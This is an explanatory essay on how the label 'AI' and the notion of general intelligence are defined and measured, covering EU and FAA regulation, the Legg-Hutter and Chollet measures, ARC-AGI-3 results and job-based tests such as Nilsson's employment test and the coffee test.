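In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) rejected the argument that the chess computer wasn't intelligent because it searched "blindly". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to break it down into small steps that aren't intelligent themselves, and that a single neuron doesn't understand chess either. If a grandmaster's insight comes from unconsciously comparing a position with 10,000 others, a computer that did the same would look just as blind. He compared saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess to saying that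 an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings.

McDermott still thought Deep Blue had very little intelligence, because it was so narrow. It could win a game but couldn't recognize a chess piece or talk about the game afterward. An autopilot is narrow in the same way, since it can hold a course to Lyon but has no concept of what Lyon is.

Narrowness is a good reason to say that a machine isn't very intelligent, but it is a much worse guide to whether people call it AI. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and Denning and Lewis report that it reached grandmaster level in nine hours. Someone who watched only its chess games could not see any difference in breadth that put it in a different category from Deep Blue. The playing strength that made Deep Blue famous has since become ordinary. Kasparov wrote after AlphaZero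 appeared that a chess app on a phone can now be stronger than Deep Blue.

### Seven machines

The table below applies the four explanations to seven machines. The second column is a rough judgment of what people call each machine. The technique, history and breadth columns each give the label the machine would have if only that explanation mattered, and the AI-effect column shows what has happened to the label. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it.

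| Machine | Do people call it AI? | Technique | History | AI effect | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Not AI | Not AI | Never had the label | Not AI |
| Autopilot | Seldom | Not AI | Not AI | Never had the label | Not AI |
| Minimax chess program | Less than they used to | AI only if search counts as inference | AI | Largely lost it | Not AI |
| Medical expert system | Yes, as an older kind | AI only if inference is enough | AI | Kept it, but disappointed its builders | Not AI |
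| Spam filter | Specialists do | AI | Mixed | Fading in everyday speech | Not AI |
| ACAS X | The FAA does | AI | Not AI | Gained it by changing technique | Not AI |
| Language model | Yes | AI | AI | Still has it | AI |

No column matches the usage in every row. If breadth were the test, only the language model would count as AI. Going by history would exclude ACAS X, which comes from the aviation industry and replaced an older collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Yet the FAA now gives ACAS X as an example of AI already in use, even though it does the same job as TCAS. Engineers designed TCAS around particular scenarios, whereas ACAS X uses weighted risk models that, according to the FAA, came from machine learning.

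Classifying systems by technique comes closest to how people use the label "AI" today. TCAS and ACAS X do the same job, as do a minimax chess program and AlphaZero, and in each pair people have applied the label to the system that learned. But if learning is a requirement, most AI researchers before the 1990s weren't working on AI. Bender (2026) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies.

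People hesitate little over whether to call an autopilot AI, because its rules, its history and its narrowness are all reasons not to. But these reasons don't show how difficult or valuable its work is. A forecaster who promises "AI in the cockpit" could mean a learned replacement for a function that aircraft have had for decades.

### Where the European Union draws the line

Legislators can't leave the question open, because a law on AI has to apply to some machines and not others. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains a long definition of an "AI system". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), dated July 29, 2025, divide it into seven elements. An ordinary autopilot meets most of them:

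- An AI system is machine-based, as an autopilot obviously is.
- It operates with some degree of autonomy. An autopilot moves the controls by itself.
- It may adapt after deployment. The word "may" makes this optional, so an autopilot doesn't fail by staying the same.
- It has explicit or implicit objectives, such as a selected altitude.
- It infers from its input how to generate outputs.
- Those outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A command to raise the nose is arguably a decision.
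- The outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment, and an autopilot's outputs move an aircraft.

The Commission calls inference an "indispensable condition" for a system to count as AI, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that rely on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission doesn't mention autopilots, but a conventional one seems to fall under this exclusion.

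"Inference" has a wider meaning than usual here, because it covers how developers built the system as well as what it does in use. The Commission accepts two families of techniques, which are machine learning, with the spam filter as an example, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which include expert systems and "search and optimisation methods". It excludes basic data processing, such as an ordinary spreadsheet, and very simple predictions, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's. It also excludes "classical heuristics", which are hand-written rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, and some tools for mathematical optimization.

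The two lists overlap. Search methods count as AI, and minimax is a search method. But the Commission gives a minimax chess program as an example of a classical heuristic that isn't AI, because the program can assess positions without learning from data. Early medical expert systems didn't learn from data either, and the Commission calls them a "prominent example" of AI. Later in the same document it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two kinds apart.

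Age is a stranger criterion. The Commission comes close to writing the AI effect into official guidance when it says that many years of established use could be one sign that a system does only basic data processing.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, objected in February 2025, as soon as the Commission first published its guidance. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the reasoning about age "bizarre", and the passage is still in the July text. ICCL also objected to the treatment of logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The Commission lists it among the optimization methods outside the definition. ICCL argues that it clearly falls within the definition when an agency uses it to decide who is eligible for public benefits, a use the Act treats as high-risk.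 ICCL adds that the Commission contradicts the Act's preamble by admitting that the excluded methods can infer but denying that they go beyond basic data processing.

ICCL is right that a method's age should not matter. If a statistical model wrongly refuses someone a benefit, it makes no difference to that person whether the method is three years old or sixty. But the Commission has to exclude some software. Denning and Lewis complained in 2019 that an OECD report defined AI so broadly that any software would qualify, and a law with that scope would apply to every payroll program in Europe.

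Sonia Cissé, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, thinks it is impossible to draw a sharp line between AI and other software. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, she cites DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a clear example of AI and the arcade game Frogger as a clear example of software that isn't. She would have preferred the Commission to presume, for now, that only certain technologies such as machine learning count as AI. That would be easier to apply, though it would exclude some rule-based systems.

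The confusion may matter less than it seems. The Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, because most of its obligations depend on what a system is used for. Cissé expects the sophisticated systems in heavily regulated uses to usually count as AI on any reading. ICCL's benefits example is the exception, because a simple method can do serious harm there. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

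### Why the FAA allows no AI copilots

An aviation regulator has to find out whether a particular piece of equipment is safe. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released on July 24, 2024, according to The Air Current, opens with a definition of AI that includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition is broad enough to cover an autopilot, but the rest of the document focuses on a smaller group of systems, those that are "learned, rather than designed".

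The FAA cares about this because its usual methods depend on a designer being able to explain every part of a design. Engineers start with what the aircraft must do, derive requirements for each system and then for each component, and check every level against the one above. They can't trace a neural network's weights this way, because nobody derived them from a requirement. The FAA expects to rely more on extensive testing, but acknowledges that the industry lacks an accepted method.

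It also separates "learned AI" from "learning AI". A network that recognizes runways in camera images is learned AI if its developers train it on the ground and then freeze it. The FAA can assess that version, and the developers have to show that each update is safe before they install it. If the network keeps adjusting itself after every landing, it is learning AI, and the version in flight soon differs from the one that was tested. The FAA treats learning AI as a research topic. The AIA, which represents the US aerospace industry, wants regulators to keep the distinction.

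The roadmap recommends starting where failures would do the least harm, for example in small drones and experimental aircraft. Weitering (2024) reported in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* that it is a "living document" and does not predict how quickly AI will arrive. Progress since then has been mostly in research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still found uncertainty about how to certify AI for flight control and collision avoidance. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) works through the safety case for a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Conventional autopilots have long done this using radio beams, but this system counts as AI because of how its developers built it.

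The FAA is strictest about language. Under its principle "Avoid Personification", AI "cannot be a copilot but can perform autopilot functions". Holding a heading is a task, and the FAA doesn't mind whether a formula or a neural network does it. A copilot's role includes responsibility for the flight, and the FAA holds that only people and companies can be responsible. If an AI system fails, the people who designed and maintained it are accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else.

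The rule is also meant to prevent false expectations. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail like one, by getting tired or misunderstanding an instruction, and may try to reason with it. The FAA wants pilots to learn the system's actual modes and malfunctions, as they already must with an ordinary autopilot.

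## What makes a system general, and can that be measured?

A system could bundle together a thousand narrow programs, such as one that keeps an aircraft at its altitude, one that plays chess, one that filters spam, and one that fills in tax forms. Few would call this system general, even though it would be broader than most people by a simple count of tasks.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) distinguishes coverage, the range of tasks a system can handle, from adaptation, the ability to adjust to a new task without a person redesigning the system. A box of a thousand programs, each written for a different task, has wide coverage but no adaptation. If nobody has written a program for planning a funeral, the box can't plan one, and it will be no better at it after a hundred families have asked.

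It would also struggle with work that spans several programs. A pilot with a sick passenger has to weigh medical advice, fuel and fog together. Three programs that each handle one of these would not produce a decision about where to land.

A larger box would have fewer gaps. If it held ten million programs and had a good way of choosing among them, a user might go years without finding a gap, and an employer might not care how the box did the work. Whether such a box is general depends on whether generality means doing many things or being able to learn them, and the best-known definitions differ on this.

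### Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence without referring to people at all. Intelligence, they wrote, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) quote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. Legg and Hutter turned the sentence into a sum:

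Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all computable environments, which means every environment that a computer program could simulate.
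- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Mathematicians call this its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ(π) is the result, which Legg and Hutter called the agent's universal intelligence.

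Suppose there were only three environments, whose shortest programs were 3, 5 and 10 bits long. Their weights would be 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. An agent that performed perfectly in the two simpler environments and failed in the third would score about 0.156, while an agent that performed perfectly only in the third would score about 0.001.

The agent has to work out from its observations which environment it is in, so the box of programs would need a way to pick the right program. If it had one, its score would come almost entirely from its thousand environments. The score would be the same if it had learned its skills instead of getting them from programmers.

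The weights also mean that nearly all of the score comes from tiny environments that no one has been employed to deal with. If the shortest program for the rules of chess took 300 bits, which is probably too few, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10^90. Bookkeeping would have an even smaller weight.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, mainly because K is uncomputable. To prove that a program is the shortest for some environment, a mathematician would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which is which. The infinite number of terms in the sum is a smaller problem, because the later ones are tiny. The weights also change with the programming language. Researchers could test an agent on a sample of simple environments, but Legg and Hutter acknowledged that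 there were practical problems in turning their definition into a usable test.

### Chollet's alternative

François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, proposed a different measure in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the new tasks differ from those it practiced.

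For example, suppose two beginners reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the one who needed 50 games is more intelligent, as long as both started with the same knowledge. The box rates very poorly by this definition because all its skill came from the people who wrote the programs, and it acquires no more on its own.

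Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on colored grids. The player sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, which is close to a collection of narrow programs.

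The puzzles later became easier to practice for. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar ones, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful solutions. The foundation suspects this happened, deliberately or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the numbers in the grids by the correct colors, although it had not been told which color each number stood for.

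### What a player sees in ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colors, and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click on a square. The grid changes only when the player acts. The player gets no instructions about the controls or the goal, and the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

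Each of the 135 games has several levels that build on one another. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and kept the other 110 private so that developers could not train on them. It also checked that random button-pressing would hardly ever get past the first level.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

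If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and an AI system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and a system gets nothing for levels it doesn't finish. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

The foundation set the baselines by testing members of the public at a test center in San Francisco. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 of them and repeats the claim that people can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two people finished each game, usually out of about ten who tried it, not that a typical person finishes them all. All ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Across the 25 public games, the published figures add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%.

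*momom2's Shortform*, on an online forum, accuses the foundation of choosing its measures to guarantee high human scores and punish anything lower. The complaint about the human scores is fair, because the baseline for a level is the median among people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. But the squaring doesn't explain why AI systems did so badly at first. The testers stop a system when it has used five times the human number of actions, so one that finished every level just inside the limit would score 4% (one fifth squared). The best AI score at launch was 0.5%, which means the models were failing to finish most levels.

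### From under 1% to 100%

That changed within six months. The table gives scores on private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results* and its separate reports. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's announcement on GPT-6.2 Astra, and another Mowshowitz review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
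|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two set-ups differ in how much of a model's reasoning is kept between moves. In the standard one, the model keeps any notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning. In the adapted one, the software keeps the model's reasoning from move to move and summarizes the record when it grows too long.

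OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues for the adapted version by saying that the company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning and that its products let them do so. ARC Prize replied that it used the same settings for every company to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has published both kinds of score since September.

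Both sides have a point, because the adapted score is more useful for judging what a customer's system can do, and the standard score is more useful for comparing models from several companies. The choice of score can reverse the models' order. Fable 5.2 scored higher than GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard set-up but lower on the adapted one.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would be misleading, though, because both the model and the software around it (the harness) changed. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, is also misleading. Similar settings had only tripled the older model's scores, so the new model must have contributed a great deal.

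Some software gives much more specific help. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three of the public games. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on yet another. The foundation excludes software like this from its official scores because some of the intelligence comes from the people who wrote it. It runs a separate contest for purpose-built systems, which can do well on a test of general intelligence and still be narrow. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, reached 72.56%.

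GPT-6 Astra had no such preparation, according to the foundation's rules for official results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that, with the adapted set-up, the model beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The model invented its own shorthand for each game. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

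The foundation now finds that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The test measures efficiency in moves but not in money. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set, while the human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The test also does not account for anything a model read before it started. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet and would learn better than people do from far less reading. That objection is closer to Chollet's definition, which takes earlier experience into account, than Chollet's test is.

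ARC Prize does not say that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it said in advance that a perfect score would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most real work lacks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, makes a similar point and expects the model to do best where a computer can check the answer. Still, ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and machines now do that for one unfamiliar family of skills.

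### The "Levels of AGI" grid

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind took a less mathematical approach in 2023. Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general systems, and six rows for how well a system performs compared with people. These were some of their examples:

| Level | Standard | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
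| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a writing checker | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

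The grid separates breadth from skill. AlphaFold is at the top of the narrow column, while the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which is far less skilled, is near the bottom of the general column. The box stays in the narrow column however many programs it holds, because a general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

Models have improved so much since 2023 that the examples are now mainly of historical interest. The grid's lasting weakness is that it came without a set of tasks. A general system's level depends on how it does on "most" tasks, so two people with different lists of tasks could put the same model in different rows.

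### Ten abilities at ten percent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Psychologists have spent more than a century deciding which mental tasks to test, and the paper bases its tests on a model of human abilities from that work, Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built the theory by studying which test scores tend to go together. If people who do well on one kind of puzzle also do well on another, the two probably draw on a shared ability.

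The framework scores ten abilities, each counting for 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The models were strong in areas that depend on knowledge but very weak at storing long-term memories.

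A single percentage is easy to misread. A score of 57% does not mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of jobs, or that developers had covered 57% of the distance to AGI. It can also hide a serious gap. Consider a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storing memories:

(9 × 100% + 1 × 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

A system with this profile could not hold most jobs, even though its score of 90% sounds close to human. As an office assistant, it could answer almost any single question very well, but each morning it would have forgotten the client, the previous day's decision and the mistake that somebody had already corrected twice.

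Another system could score 90% on all ten abilities and get the same total, though it would probably be a far better assistant. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give 90% for this system and 0% for the one without memory. If the latter's memory score rose to 10%, its ordinary average would be 91%, but its geometric mean would be about 79%.

No averaging formula is right for every job. A translator who works on one page at a time can manage with little long-term memory, and a text editor does not need hearing. Software can also make up for some missing abilities. An assistant that keeps good files may not need to remember the client, and the adapted set-up in ARC-AGI-3 makes up for some of what a model would otherwise forget. Whether that counts as the system's own memory depends on what the tester includes in the system.

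### DeepMind's profiles

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework that lists ten faculties and does not combine them into a single total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (such as knowing the limits of one's own knowledge) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

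The framework has three steps:

1. Testers give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check them.
2. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
3. They work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten results as a profile.

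Here, the system without memory would have a profile with nine high scores and one at the bottom of the scale, rather than a misleadingly high 90% overall. Burnell and colleagues would expect it to fail at some things that most people can do. The box of programs would have a similar gap in learning.

Their middle standard is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties. This is much more demanding than matching an average person, and most people would not meet it. If the ten scores were independent, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so the true share would be larger, but still less than half. As with "100% solvable" games, "human level" here describes a standard assembled from many people.

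The paper introducing the framework profiles only hypothetical systems, because good tests don't yet exist for every faculty. DeepMind identified the largest gaps in testing for five of the ten faculties (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition) and offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of them. Several of these matter a great deal to an employer. A new bookkeeper, for example, has to learn the firm's habits, notice when to ask for help and judge how to tell the owner bad news.

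### Are language models general, and are people?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig think AI became general years ago. They argued in 2023 that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" because it makes other tasks possible. He told Musser that language models have no clean separation between language and reasoning, but he accepts that people are different, since some patients who lose their language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

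Even an early chatbot will write a sea shanty about value-added tax if asked, although no programmer foresaw the request. This is a good argument that a language model is not a collection of separate programs. Kriuk would answer that larger models have mostly come to cover more tasks, and that people still do much of the adapting when they write prompts or retrain a model for a new purpose.

The disagreement is largely about what counts as a new task. Language models could write a shanty about tax in 2023, but that task combines two familiar things in an unfamiliar way. A game with unknown rules has much less in it that is familiar. The foundation reports that language models which answer at once, without working through a problem first, still did poorly on the simple grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. So the models of 2023 can reasonably be called general in the range of requests they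 could attempt, but they were poor at learning something truly unfamiliar. Results from September 2026 onward make it much harder to claim that the best current models share this weakness.

Ben Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra lacked a creative spark and only did faster what he could have done himself. Burnell and colleagues leave creativity out of their ten faculties, partly because people disagree so much about the quality of anything new, but they include some of its ingredients, such as the ability to produce many different ideas. Goertzel's standard for "general" is also demanding, since most people couldn't do anything that he couldn't do himself with enough time.

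Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, reject generality as a goal because they argue that human generality is an illusion. In their view, evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and recognizing objects, and people call these abilities general because they can't perceive what they are missing. For example, Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is superb compared with other people but weak compared with an ordinary chess program, so they conclude that he is not objectively good at chess.

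Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The reply is correct, but Carlsen's losses to computers show only that human skill has limits. His abilities are still broad, since he can also learn to cook, follow a court case and comfort a friend, which no chess program can do. In everyday speech, "general" means broad compared with a calculator or an autopilot, not unlimited.

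Their case for specialization is stronger. A system that spends a fixed budget studying one task should usually beat a system that spreads the same budget over a thousand. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method is best when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to learn, while real tasks overlap. Arithmetic helps with both bookkeeping and fuel planning, so a system that learns both tasks only has to learn arithmetic once. The advantage of specialization therefore depends on how much the tasks have in common, which the theorem doesn't measure.

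Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything important they do and can also do tasks that people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns a new task. This is more practical than a checklist of skills, because testers can measure speed on a few new tasks without listing every task. Their view is close to Chollet's, although they criticize him for keeping the word "general". But somebody still has to decide which tasks are important, and a system that learns games quickly may not learn to run a warehouse quickly.

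### What a profile of abilities leaves out

Burnell and colleagues say that tests of cognitive faculties can't replace tests of a system in the work it will do. They also leave out speed and what they call propensities, both of which would matter to an employer. A system that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute. Propensities are what a system tends to do rather than what it can do, such as how readily it takes risks.

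GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a model can score very well on a test and still be much less useful than its score suggests. It was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players must discover the goal without instructions. Yet Mowshowitz, reviewing it ten days after its release, found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what a user wanted. Each game has one hidden goal, and the screen shows when the player has reached it. By contrast, a manager who asks an assistant to "tidy up" a contract may want better punctuation or a new liability clause, and may not point out a wrong guess until after the client has signed.

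Even if a complete and accurate profile showed that a system scored above the median on all ten faculties, a hospital manager would still not know whether it could write discharge letters from messy notes, how often it would leave out a drug allergy, or how long a doctor would need to check each letter. Two people with identical test results can do different jobs because they have different training, tools, colleagues and permission to act. Definitions based on economic work, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, start from jobs rather than faculties.

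## What work is a general system expected to do?

A useful job description says what the worker is given to work on, which tools they can use, what they must produce, how much they may decide alone and how good the result must be. Several researchers and company heads have described general systems in roughly this way, by naming work instead of mental faculties. Their descriptions differ so much that a machine could fit one perfectly and be useless for another.

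### Every job on the list

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research at Stanford, wanted to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass it, programs would have to do the jobs people are paid to do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of jobs that machines did acceptably. The Foresight Institute blog post *Robo Habilis* reprints Nilsson's 2005 passage on the test with his sample of 22 jobs, including paralegal, geographer, roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. The sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008).

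"Dishwasher" is a useful example because it is the name of both a job and a machine. The machine washes the plates, but the person also scrapes and carries them, unblocks the drain, and tells the chef when the clean pans are running out.

Nilsson expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. People do all of them, so his answer was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" He later relaxed the test to require only that machines be able to perform the jobs, whether or not they actually did. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) gives part of his reason, which is that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did.

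MIRI suggests running the test with a fixed list of important jobs and a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American truck driver's license. It concedes that this is a bit unfair, since no single person could pass a long list of these exams. The exams also leave out much of each job, such as a truck driver's having to find out why a warehouse has refused a delivery.

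In the abstract of his paper, Nilsson argued for "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and against building a special machine for each. A collection of 1,500 narrow programs could still, in principle, get full marks.

His fraction also gives every job title the same weight, so geographers count as much as retail salespeople, who are far more numerous. OpenAI's charter, quoted in section 1, uses economic value instead, but it doesn't explain how to measure "most" of the valuable work. Imagine a town where 60 people drive, clean and stack shelves for $30,000 a year each, and 40 people have desk jobs at $70,000. If everyone works the same hours, the desk workers do 40% of the hours but earn $2.8 million of the $4.6 million wage bill, or 61%. A system that outperformed every desk worker but couldn't do physical work would do most of the town's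 work by pay but less than half by hours. Neither measure counts unpaid work, such as a parent looking after a child at home.

OpenAI has since written more about what would be left to people if a system outperformed them at most work. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that Sam Altman, the chief executive, published that April as less about a future AGI and more about the present. OpenAI's *Our principles* also commits the company to updating its positions as it learns. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will set the pace of progress within a few years, but leaves people to choose the direction, make the trade-offs and decide "what is worth doing".

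### Coffee in a stranger's kitchen

In 2007 Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, told PC World that he doubted robots would ever manage to make coffee in a home they had not seen before. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the remark into a test. The robot starts outside the front door of an ordinary home and has to do the following:

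1. Knock or ring, explain itself to the householder and wait for an invitation.
2. Find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment.
3. Make the coffee to the householder's taste.
4. Serve it in another room.

The robot may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically, and the householder has no special knowledge of robots. Adams and colleagues estimate that a ten-year-old could manage this in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

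The test is hard because nobody sets up the problem for the robot. The pot may be dirty, or the filters may be behind the cereal, and the robot has to discover this itself. Adams and colleagues thought the test would be extremely difficult to cheat on. Engineers could store the manual of every coffee machine ever sold, but they couldn't program the arm movements for every combination of machine, jar and worktop. Adams and colleagues argued that the only practical solution would be a robot that could learn household chores in general.

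People have wrongly argued before that a task required general intelligence. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor", but chess programs later succeeded by searching through possible moves. MIRI points out that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have thought that only a general intelligence could drive in traffic, but Google built its self-driving cars with the help of very precise maps of almost every road they would use. Prepared maps would help less in the coffee test, because the robot's makers don't know which house it will enter.

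MIRI ranked the coffee test as probably easier than getting a university degree. The order has turned out differently, since language models were doing well on professional exams by 2023, while robots still have trouble in kitchens. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved well when they only had to answer in writing, but they often failed to understand what was around them when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the failure rates don't represent everyday use.

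Results for physical work depend heavily on the test. Sina Tech's *具身操控双双封0* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for physical manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on ten real workplace scenes, with jobs such as making coffee and working a till. Yet Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite experiments in which an Astra model handled objects better than the leading models made specially for robots. Start-ups have begun to test humanoid robots in homes, but experts interviewed for CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) said wider use was still years away.

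### The remote worker and the coder

Most recent descriptions include only work that a person could do through a computer. The best known is the "drop-in remote worker" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. This system would join a company much as a new employee does, learn how the company works, message colleagues, use their software, and work independently for weeks at a time to finish a project.

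A company that buys ordinary software usually has to change its routines to suit the program, but a "drop-in" worker would fit into the existing ones. Aschenbrenner concluded that the economic effects could arrive quite suddenly, because companies that had not reorganized to use weaker models could adopt the stronger one without reorganizing. This assumes that the system can learn what nobody has written down, such as which customer always pays late and whose approval really counts. It also assumes companies will give software the passwords and spending limit they give a new employee.

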